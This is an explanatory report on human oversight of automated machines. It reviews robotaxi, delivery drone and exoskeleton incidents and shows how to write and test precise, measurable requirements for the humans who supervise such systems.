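All seven companies told the Senate that their vehicles would disregard unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question it sent because its own assessment was uncertain. In Austin, the assistant's answer determined what the car did, so the assistant had a safety-critical task even though the car controlled its own motion throughout. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held a US licence and whether delay caused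 the error. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the use of overseas staff does not explain it.

Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier because some stopped for school buses and then set off too soon, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had new software by 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether that fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix, but nearly a year had passed since then, so the rate may still have fallen. However, a software change could not have fully solved the problem if a remote assistant could still give the wrong answer.

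**Tesla's remote drivers** have had at least three crashes. In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so an operator took over, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove an Austin robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reports a third crash, in Houston. Both Austin cars had an employee on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

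Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is true of any collection of crash reports. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of successful interventions. The 10 mph limit probably reduced the damage, since a car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the energy it has at 30 mph. But the operators hit stationary objects even at low speed, so they may not have had a clear enough view of the car's surroundings.

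Cruise's worst crash happened too quickly for a remote assistant to help. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's remote staff could advise its cars, but this one began the manoeuvre without their advice.

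Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators said the company had not initially told them about the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise for leaving the dragging out of crash reports.

In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child in Santa Monica, California. The car stopped in its lane, and the child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. The stop gave a person time to find out where the child was before the car moved again. However, according to Waymo's letter, its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a remote operator confirms the move. This is safe only if the car can reliably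 tell that nobody is underneath it.

### Amazon's drones and the crane

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone is meant to avoid obstacles by itself while remote staff supervise the flight. At 9:49 a.m. on 1 October 2025, one hit the boom of a crane in Tolleson, Arizona (NTSB, 2025). A second MK30, which has a separate NTSB record, hit the same crane at 9:58 while the crane operator was examining the damage from the first collision. A battery caught fire, but the NTSB recorded no injuries.

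Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. It had been standing for nearly two hours when the drones hit it. Amazon found no fault in its system and added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. Inspections would help only if staff repeated them during the day, because one at dawn would have missed this crane.

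The nine minutes between the collisions matter most for human oversight. The drones could not share information about the crane, but the loss of the first one gave Amazon's staff a reason to stop flights on that route. The NTSB's factual records do not establish what the staff saw or when. A rule to hold or reroute the other drones after one disappears in flight, until somebody knows why, would have removed the need for a quick diagnosis.

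The NTSB decided not to investigate a later Amazon drone incident in Texas that caused only minor damage, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Investigators tend to choose serious cases, so their files provide little evidence of how often supervisors catch a problem in time.

### Exoskeleton injuries

Published studies of exoskeletons mostly report minor harm, such as red or broken skin where the device touches the body. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, found that these problems most often appeared when patients first wore a device or after training became more intense. Therapists could usually fix them by adjusting the fit, the settings or the exercises.

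Fractures are the main serious injury from exoskeletons. In a randomised trial, *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, 15.4 per cent of the exoskeleton group and 16.9 per cent of the comparison group had at least one serious adverse event of any kind. Two participants had exoskeleton-related fractures while first standing and stepping, without falling. The researchers suspected that the heel bones might already have been broken. After they added foot X-rays to the screening, no more device-related fractures occurred.

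Screening does not always work. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session, despite passing a physiotherapist's checks. It cites a review that put the incidence of fractures at 3.4 per cent. People who have used a wheelchair for years often have fragile leg bones and may not feel a break. A stop button offers little protection because the wearer and a therapist beside them may both be unable to notice this injury as it happens.

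Falls seem rare among exoskeleton users, but researchers take strong precautions against them. All 15 studies in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* used safeguards such as an overhead tether or a person standing close by. In one study, programming errors in the exoskeleton caused two participants to fall a total of three times, and faulty crutches caused a third to fall more than ten times. The tether caught the participants when they fell. At home, a companion would have had to catch them, and no study in the review tested whether a companion could do this.

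Missing information is the larger problem. Of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, only 36 reported anything about adverse effects. A study that does not mention injuries may have had none, or the researchers may not have looked for them. That review and the one on gait speed appear to describe the same falls but disagree on how many participants fell because of programming errors.

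The FDA's public database of device reports also covers home use, but it cannot provide an injury rate because reports may be incomplete or unverified and nobody records how many hours people spent walking in the devices. A trial with a comparison group gives better evidence. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* recorded 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with the ABLE exoskeleton and 31 in 100 with leg braces. This favours the exoskeleton, although most of the events were skin damage or pain and the sessions took place in a clinical trial.

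### Failures that recur and failures that do not

In all three industries, machines failed without giving people a useful warning. Uber's software detected the danger too late, BlueCruise did not brake for stationary cars, Amazon's drones flew into a crane, and programming errors in some exoskeletons threw their wearers off balance. Better training would have helped only if people could detect the problem themselves. In the Austin school bus case, by contrast, the car requested help and the person gave the wrong answer.

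Problems also arise when a machine starts moving again too soon after stopping, whether by itself or under an operator's control. Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, Waymo's cars set off before school buses had finished loading, and Tesla's operators drove stuck cars into obstacles. Stopping was easier than establishing that it was safe to move again, which either a person or the machine had to do. With walking exoskeletons, however, stopping can itself be dangerous.

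Long periods of inattention are mainly a problem for people who supervise from inside the car. The known mistakes by remote staff happened during tasks that lasted seconds or minutes, while the person was actively working on them. Fatigue rules and eye-tracking are therefore unlikely to prevent such mistakes, but a clearer camera view or a second opinion on a critical question might.

Machines in a fleet can all make the same mistake because they share software, whereas one private driver's distraction need not affect the next driver. Two drones with the same software and map can hit the same crane, and a wrong assumption about school buses can affect thousands of robotaxis. However, a fleet's operator can stop every machine as soon as one fails, provided that somebody recognises the failure in time and has the authority to stop them.

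## Writing a human-role requirement that can be checked

No test could prove that a company had broken the rule "a human shall oversee the system". The Uber employee who was watching television in Tempe satisfied it, and so did the Waymo assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them. One check for Article 14 is to confirm that an operator can take control at any time. That requirement is more definite than the rule above, but an engineer can do the check without learning anything about the operator.

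A requirement that also covers the person needs seven parts.

| Part | What the engineer writes down | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Which person has the task | Two people each assume that the other is watching |
| Triggering event | What starts the clock | Nobody can tell whether a response was late |
| Information | What the person sees, hears or feels | The person has to guess |
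| Action | What the person can do about it | The person notices the problem but cannot solve it |
| Time allowed | How long the person has to finish the action | A correct answer comes too late |
| Success rate | How often the person must succeed | One good demonstration passes for proof |
| Fallback | What the machine does if the person fails | One person's mistake is enough to cause an accident |

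The requirement needs to name a specific role because control rooms divide the work. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a remote operator looks after an individual vehicle, a fleet manager watches the whole fleet and delegates tasks, and the two share the monitoring. If a rule made "the control centre" responsible for noticing a stalled van, each might leave it to the other.

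The fallback is the part designers most easily overlook. Remote staff often help a car through a place its own software cannot handle, such as a construction site. If the radio link fails there, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software is outside the conditions it was designed for. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The manufacturer would then have to prove that its own equipment works, instead of relying on a network whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee. Braking in a straight line may not be enough. Several of the same researchers earlier simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle following and concluded that it could be unsafe.

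### Finding the dangerous actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of finding hazards, including those that arise when every component works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next they identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and finally they work out how each could come about.

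A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to a remote assistant who gives a robotaxi permission to proceed.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody provides it | The car waits in a junction and blocks an ambulance | A time limit for answering |
| Somebody provides it when it is dangerous | The car passes a school bus that is loading | A maximum error rate, or a second opinion about school buses |
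| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A child steps out before the permission arrives | Permission that expires after a few seconds |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car applies the same permission to the next bus | Permission for one manoeuvre only |

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that analysts can add a model of the operator's knowledge, intentions and interaction with the system. For the Austin assistant, the model would include what the camera showed and what the assistant believed about the bus. Analysts could then tell whether the picture was poor or the assistant misunderstood the traffic rules, two problems that need different remedies.

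STPA can show that a late answer is dangerous, but it can't show how late is too late or how often answers will be that late, because those questions require quantitative analysis.

### The time condition

A person can prevent harm only if four intervals fit into the time that the hazard allows:

detection + notification + understanding + action < time until harm becomes unavoidable

Detection lasts until the machine recognises the event. Notification lasts until the alert reaches the person, so it includes any delay in the link. Understanding lasts until the person knows what to do, and action includes the time the machine takes to respond to the command.

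Suppose a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second requests permission to cross a road when it is six metres from the kerb. It will reach the road in four seconds, so a remote assistant who needs 15 seconds to understand the scene cannot meet the condition, however well trained. If the robot stops before sending the request, the same assistant has plenty of time. An engineer can often satisfy the condition more easily by changing what the machine does while it waits than by speeding up the person.

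Published takeover times, as Liang and colleagues define them, leave out detection and may end before the driver has understood the scene, so they cover only part of the total time. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or merely complied with the request, and the reply may express confidence in the car rather than readiness to drive.

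Feng argues that cars which hold conversations like this need a plan for how long to wait for an answer and what to do if it is ambiguous or never comes. A question is worth asking only if the answer will improve the decision enough to justify the time and attention the conversation takes. This is a research agenda, not an experiment, but the point about missing answers applies equally to a simple alarm.

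Average times from experiments are the wrong numbers for the time condition. If an engineer adds up four averages, about half of all responses will take longer than the total. Adding the times within which, say, 95 per cent of people complete each stage is safer. This will often overestimate the total, because somebody who is slow to notice an alert may be quick to act on it, although a drowsy driver is likely to be slow at every stage.

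### Stating the condition in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as speed or steering force. A recording of those quantities either satisfies or violates an STL formula, so software can check thousands of recorded takeovers without anyone interpreting the rule. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives an example for an automatic gearbox: whenever the speed is above 50 during the next 27 time units, the engine should be below 3,000 revolutions per minute within three units.

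A requirement for a car that hands over to its driver could be:

□ ( request → ◇[0,30] ( control ∨ stopping ) )

This formula means that at every moment of the journey, if the car issues a takeover request, then at some point in the next 30 seconds either the driver is in control or the car has begun its stopping manoeuvre. The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", the diamond means "at some point within the stated time", and ∨ means "or".

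Writing the rule this exactly reveals a loophole, because a car that began to stop as soon as it issued the request would satisfy the formula without giving the driver a chance to respond. The engineer therefore has to add a minimum wait, with an exception for severe failures, as Regulation 157 does.

The requirement must also define "control" as something the car can measure. If it means a hand on the wheel, a driver can pass without having seen the closed lane. Also requiring a glance at a mirror and the speedometer makes the test better but still imperfect. Both tests are substitutes for measuring whether the driver understands the situation, so the engineer has to justify the choice. Each takeover passes or fails, and the success rate is calculated separately as the share that pass.

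Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024) treated a standard this way in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, which translates the dangerous traffic situations in an ISO standard on automated driving into temporal logic.

### Why most interventions may be unnecessary

Suppose a machine takes one wrong action in 10,000. Its supervisor catches 90 per cent of the wrong actions, but also intervenes in 1 per cent of the right ones. In a million actions, the results would be:

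| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Right actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 interventions are necessary, or about one in 112. In general, if b is the share of actions that are wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the supervisor catches, and f the share of right actions in which the supervisor intervenes:

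share of interventions that are necessary = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

The supervisor in this example is very good at the job. Nearly all the interventions are unnecessary because the machine takes far more right actions than wrong ones. If retraining made the machine ten times more reliable, only about one intervention in 1,100 would be necessary, even with an equally skilled supervisor.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem with automatic alarms. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming, and drivers dislike false warnings.

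Needless alarms affect trust differently depending on who raises them, but in either case they can make the supervisor more reluctant to act. A person may learn to ignore a machine's alerts. If the person is the one who interrupts the machine, they may learn that it was nearly always right, and a manager who sees thousands of needless stops may ask for fewer.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong actions from their willingness to intervene. The standard version of the theory assumes two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if the supervisor in the example became reluctant enough to intervene that false alarms fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with no change in ability, the share of errors caught would fall from 90 to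 about 70 per cent. Missed errors would rise from 10 to 30 in a million actions, and still only about one intervention in 15 would be necessary.

Unnecessary interventions can also do harm, for instance when a driver brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm, and it includes the risks people introduce by intervening. A requirement should therefore limit false alarms as well as missed errors. False alarms also affect the training of a machine that learns from corrections, because more than 99 per cent of the corrections in the example would replace an action that was already right.

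It helps if the machine selects the cases that a person reviews. Suppose it flags 1 per cent of its actions, including 95 per cent of the wrong ones. If the supervisor is as accurate on the flagged cases as before, 46 per cent of interventions will be necessary. The supervisor will catch 86 per cent of all errors instead of 90, because the machine doesn't flag some of them.

The requirement must also define what counts as an action. If each steering decision is an action and the machine makes ten a second, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per action means a needless intervention every ten seconds. If an action is a whole manoeuvre and the machine starts one a minute, the same rate means one every 100 minutes.

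### How often each vehicle may ask for help

Fan-out sets a ceiling on the number of machines per person. The same reasoning also gives the number of requests that a fleet can afford:

requests per vehicle per hour = (assistants × busy limit × 3,600) / (vehicles × seconds per request)

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants. Assuming that each request takes 30 seconds and that assistants should be busy no more than 30 per cent of the time, each vehicle can make at most 70 × 0.3 × 3,600 / (3,000 × 30) = 0.84 requests an hour on average, or about one every 71 minutes. If a request takes a minute, this limit halves. Waymo does not publish the actual request rate.

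At this limit, 21 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average. Vehicles in the same city do not ask for help independently of one another. If they did, the chance of finding all 70 assistants busy would be practically zero, and the staffing would look generous.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that lights had been going out since noon without much trouble, but that at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an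 answer stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The average does not show how easily such an event can overwhelm the staff. If 829 cars each needed an assistant for 30 seconds every six minutes, they would occupy 69 assistants, leaving one of the 70 for the rest of the fleet.

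The delays also affected another human role, the staff who answer Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. Reducing the number of requests is probably a better remedy than hiring enough people for the busiest evening of the year.

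Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a staffing method for requests that arrive in batches. They had in mind a system in which one uncertain car sends several possible futures to several people at once. Their method finds the number of staff that keeps the chance of exceeding capacity below a chosen limit. The company has to decide whether to aim for immediate attention to at least part of each new batch or to all of it, which needs more people. They found that remote support is much more efficient than a safety driver in every car, but that batches have a pronounced effect on a support centre's performance.

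The same problem appears on a national scale in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). It cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. An emergency lockdown could produce 147,000 requests at once. If each request took five minutes, the last vehicle would wait about 35 minutes for help.

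A workload requirement should therefore specify the peak workload as well as the average. It should state how many vehicles may send requests at the same time, how quickly the last one must get an answer, and where that vehicle waits until then.

### Controllers that hand over in time

An engineer can also build the time condition into the software that decides when to call a person. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, give four conditions for a controller that drives by itself most of the time and occasionally needs a person:

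- **Monitoring.** It decides whether to call the person from what it has already observed, without relying on predictions.
- **Minimal intervention.** It calls only when necessary, weighing the chance of failure against the burden on the person.
- **Prescience.** It calls at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the person's response time.
- **Conditional correctness.** It drives correctly until it calls, and continues to do so for the next T − 1 steps while the person prepares to take over.

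The method treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. The engineer writes the rules that the car must follow and the moves that other road users can make. If the car can obey its rules whatever the others do, the software produces a fully automatic controller that needs no supervision. If not, the software maps the sequences of moves that could force the car to break a rule. It excludes situations fewer than T steps from failure, because calling the driver then would be too late. Among the earlier moves, it finds the set with the lowest total penalty that cuts off every route to failure. The controller watches for those moves and calls the driver when one occurs.

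In the main example, a car has to keep another car in view on a road divided into squares, and a third car may cut in and block the view. With T set to one step, the software found three movements by the other cars that should trigger a call.

The guarantee covers the car up to the handover, not what the driver does afterwards, and it depends on T being long enough. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, but the distracted drivers in Kuehn's simulator needed 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and their speed. With half-second steps, T would have to rise from 5 to 30 to allow 15 seconds. The car would then have to call the driver earlier, when the danger is less certain, so more calls will be unnecessary and the driver may stop taking them seriously.

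Later methods include more about the person. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) allows for imperfections in how people interact with the machine. Its example is a partly autonomous drone that monitors a road network with a remote operator.

### Can anyone model a person this precisely?

A driver's response depends on sleep, mood, experience and what was in the film, so any formula for it will be wrong much of the time. Researchers in the field accept this, and CPS-VO's project description *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems* calls the user "mostly unknown, uncertain, highly variable or poorly modeled".

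Engineers need only set limits on a person's behaviour, without modelling it in detail. Li and colleagues allow the driver to respond to the road in any way, and ask only for a minimum response time. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of STL that works with ranges. Its main example is an insulin pump for people with diabetes, whose blood sugar depends partly on when and what they eat. The software predicts a range for the blood sugar and compares it with the safe minimum of 70 milligrams per decilitre. A predicted range of 60 to 80 gives a margin between −10 and +10, so the patient may be in danger, and the pump acts on the worst case by giving less insulin. In simulations, the method improved safety and effectiveness for both diabetes and a partly automated car.

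A car could treat its driver similarly. If it predicts that the driver will need between 4 and 18 seconds and the hazard allows 15, the margin runs from −3 to +11 seconds, so the car should start slowing down at once.

The reply works only if a person who falls outside the bound does not cause an accident. The slowest napper in Diederichs's study took about three and a half minutes to switch off the automation, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 7.6 kilometres. A bound long enough to include that person would be useless on a motorway. The required success rate therefore has to be below 100%, with the fallback covering the failures. This is reasonable for a fallback user or a remote assistant, whose machine can stop. It is much less convincing for a driver who supervises driver assistance, because when the system misses a hazard, no alert marks the start of the response time and there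 is no fallback if the driver fails.

### Three written requirements

A dagger (†) marks an assumed value, chosen for illustration.

**A Level 3 car on a motorway.** *When the car recognises roadworks that it cannot drive through, it shall within 1 second† ask the fallback user to take over, with a sound, a vibration and a display of the closed lane. The user shall look at the road, a mirror and the speedometer and take over the steering and pedals within 30 seconds† of the request. Users shall succeed in at least 99 per cent† of requests. If the user has not taken over by then, the car shall stop before the roadworks, out of the traffic where possible.*

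At 130 km/h, the car covers about 1,120 metres in 31 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It therefore needs information about the roadworks nearly 1.3 kilometres in advance. A camera is unlikely to recognise a closed lane at that distance, so the manufacturer would need up-to-date maps or roadside broadcasts, or would have to limit the speed. At 80 km/h, 750 metres is enough. If the car's own stop fails once in 1,000† attempts, both safeguards fail in one request in 100,000, provided that the failures are independent. They may not be, since heavy rain can impair a driver and a sensor at the same time.

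**A pavement delivery robot at a crossing.** *When the robot cannot tell whether it may cross, it shall stop on the pavement and ask a remote assistant, who shall have no other task at that moment. It shall send live pictures of the signal and of traffic from both directions. The assistant shall permit or refuse the crossing within 60 seconds†, even if 20† of the fleet's 100† robots ask at once. No more than one permission in 10,000† shall be wrong. A permission shall expire after 5 seconds†, and the robot shall still avoid collisions by itself. If no answer comes, the robot shall keep to the side, leave room for a wheelchair and look for another route.*

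If each answer takes 30 seconds†, one assistant can answer two robots in the time allowed, so the company needs ten assistants for the peak. A calculation based on the average of 0.84 requests per robot per hour, with a 30 per cent limit on busy time, would give only three. If the company could show that a robot can safely wait on the pavement for three minutes, four assistants would be enough for the peak.

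**A walking exoskeleton at home.** *When a motor is 30 seconds† from overheating, the exoskeleton shall warn the wearer and a trained companion with a sound and a vibration that it uses for nothing else. The companion shall be within arm's reach† whenever the wearer walks. Within 20 seconds†, the wearer shall stop and balance on the crutches, and the companion shall steady the wearer and bring a chair. Pairs shall succeed in at least 95 per cent† of warnings. If the wearer is still standing when the motor shuts down, the exoskeleton shall hold the joints in position for at least 60 seconds† without motor power.*

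Of the 20 seconds, 5 are for noticing and understanding the warning, 3 for the wearer to stop, 4 for the companion to take hold and 8 for fetching a nearby chair. A motor that fails in mid-step without warning would leave perhaps one second† before a fall, too little for any companion to meet the time condition. The engineer must therefore have the machine prevent the fall, for example with a mechanical brake that holds the knee when the power fails. The division of tasks follows the IEC's example of a patient with crutches, but all the numbers are assumptions, which a manufacturer would have to replace with measurements of real wearers and companions.

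## Testing whether the human role works

A requirement that a remote assistant answer a delivery robot within 60 seconds is precise enough to check. An approval authority, a notified body or the company's own safety team can check it using five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it reveals best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of documents | A task that nobody has, or a person with no fallback | Whether people do what the documents assume |
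| Tests with representative users | Confusing signals and wrong beliefs about the machine | Rare errors, and habits that take months to form |
| Trials on the road or in the clinic | The effects of glare, noise, network delay and real patients | What people do without close supervision |
| Monitoring in service | Rare events and slow changes in behaviour | Why a person acted as they did |
| Retesting after a software change | Skills and expectations that no longer fit the machine | Effects that take long use to appear |

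The audit should come first, because it determines what the later tests need to cover. The assessor looks for evidence that each requirement has been met. Gaps are easy to miss under UN Regulation 185, on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in the regulation have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. An audit can also cover events too dangerous to stage, such as a network failure while forty robots are crossing roads.

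The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require the approval authority to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so simulation alone is not enough. The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for the test. But the listed scenarios, such as lane keeping, a pedestrian crossing and parking, mainly test how the vehicle drives. To test the remote operator, an assessor would have to add scenarios in which the vehicle sends a request for help.

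Manufacturers testing a device with users should interview them as well as watch them. According to the FDA's 2016 human-factors guidance, some participants make several errors without noticing, while others complete every critical task and then describe a display that nearly misled them. Interviewers should ask about each error and look for its cause. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. The interview reveals that the device needs fewer false alarms, while a log of response times would record only a missed warning.

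Some tasks have to be tested in real conditions. The FDA doubts that results from testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room would apply to a home. Clinical trials are limited in a different way, because participants usually get different training and closer supervision than later users. For example, a companion may be slower to steady an exoskeleton wearer in a kitchen than with a physiotherapist standing beside them.

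When a manufacturer changes a device, the FDA expects it to reconsider every user interaction that the change affects, directly or indirectly, and a new test can then focus on those. This includes interactions affected indirectly when retraining changes a machine's timing. Newer guidance gives manufacturers more discretion to omit test data from a submission. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, they first establish whether the change creates or affects a critical task, then consider the interface's complexity, its history of use and the adequacy of existing safeguards. A company that considers only the screen could conclude that retraining affects no task.

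For cars, the Netherlands presented an "AI management system" to a UN group in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a way to regulate how a company handles data, models and changes without approving each updated model again. This could avoid a lot of repeated work, but auditors would need to ask explicitly whether the company rechecks its drivers or assistants after an update.

### How many people are enough

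Suppose people fail at a task with probability q. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Where the number matters |
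|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Common minimum in medical usability tests |
| 20 | 14% | Convention for the controllability of driver assistance |
| 29 | 10% | Lower limit of ISO 26262's class C2 |
| 59 | 5% | The exoskeleton wearer and companion in the example above |
| 299 | 1% | Class C1, and the fallback user in the example above |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | Wrong permissions to a delivery robot in the example above |

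The FDA says that the medical convention of testing with at least 15 people is meant to find and fix faults in the interface, not to establish how often an error occurs. It calls 15 a "practical minimum" and bases the number on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Samples of 15 users found 97 per cent of the known problems on average and never less than 90 per cent, and doubling the sample to 30 added only about two percentage points. The 97 per cent refers only to problems that the experiment had found, and a problem that affects one user in 1,000 had only a 6 per cent chance of appearing among the 60.

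*What is an appropriate sample size?* notes that other regulators who accept IEC 62366 set no sample size, but manufacturers still need to meet the prevailing standard of care. A European exoskeleton company would therefore probably test about 15 people per group too.

The number of test drivers used for cars comes from a reliability calculation. Under ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), an industry document on driver assistance, if 20 ordinary drivers all cope with a fault, that is enough to show at least 85 per cent controllability. The code accepts this result for class C2, although C2 requires at least 90 per cent, which would take 29 drivers to show. The code also allows a route to final proof in which the development team itself recommends sign-off.

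These figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 per cent from 299 to 473. A good design can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

They also assume that the trials are independent. If 15 people each do 20 trials, the company has 300 results from only 15 people. Somebody who misreads a symbol will probably misread it every time, so the extra trials provide little information about errors of that kind. Practice also distorts the result, as it did in the takeover experiments.

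User tests are therefore good at finding design faults, but they cannot show that people will almost never fail. A company can support a stronger safety claim by testing the machine's fallback separately. If 59 users complete the test without a failure, and the machine's own safe stop works in all of 2,995 trials, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Both safeguards would fail together in at most about one case in 20,000, provided their failures are independent. Showing the same limit with user tests alone would take nearly 60,000 participants. The safe-stop trials need no volunteers, and a robot can repeat many of them overnight.

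### Two proposals for the UN guidance

On 30 April 2026 the European Commission proposed explanations for two paragraphs of the draft UN regulation on automated driving, and the two explanations treat user numbers very differently.

Under the first proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises it, manufacturers should test the system with people who have the range of behaviours, skills and characteristics they can reasonably expect among users, not only with engineers. The Commission would also encourage manufacturers to provide calculations explaining the number of participants and the assumptions behind it.

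The second issue is whether a manufacturer has tested the fallback response sufficiently. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission's revision removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. "Sufficient" would instead refer to the scope of the tests, and manufacturers would explain which scenarios they chose and how many.

The removal can be defended where the fallback is for the car to stop itself, because the variety of roads and faults then matters more than the number of people. A number in guidance may also become a target, so that every manufacturer tests exactly that many users. But where a person has to take over, adding scenarios cannot make up for testing too few people. If one driver in eight would misread a warning, ten participants might still all understand it, even across a hundred scenarios.

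The first proposal would be more useful to an assessor, because a manufacturer that shows its calculation has to state what its test can prove. If it tested 20 users and none failed, it would have to acknowledge that up to 14 per cent of users might still fail. However, guidance can only encourage manufacturers to show their calculations. WP.29 had the latest version of the guidance on its November agenda and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

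### What to count in service

Once machines are in use, companies can collect five measures of how well the human role works. Existing reporting rules would capture only some of them.

| Measure | What it may reveal | Closest reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests | Somebody is absent, asleep or overloaded | Regulation 171 counts safe stops after a driver ignores the warnings |
| Late takeovers | The machine allows too little time | Not on Regulation 171's list |
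| Overrides | The person disagrees with the machine | Regulation 171 counts deactivations by the system, not by the driver |
| Near misses | Another safeguard, or luck, prevented a crash | Not a separate item on Regulation 171's list |
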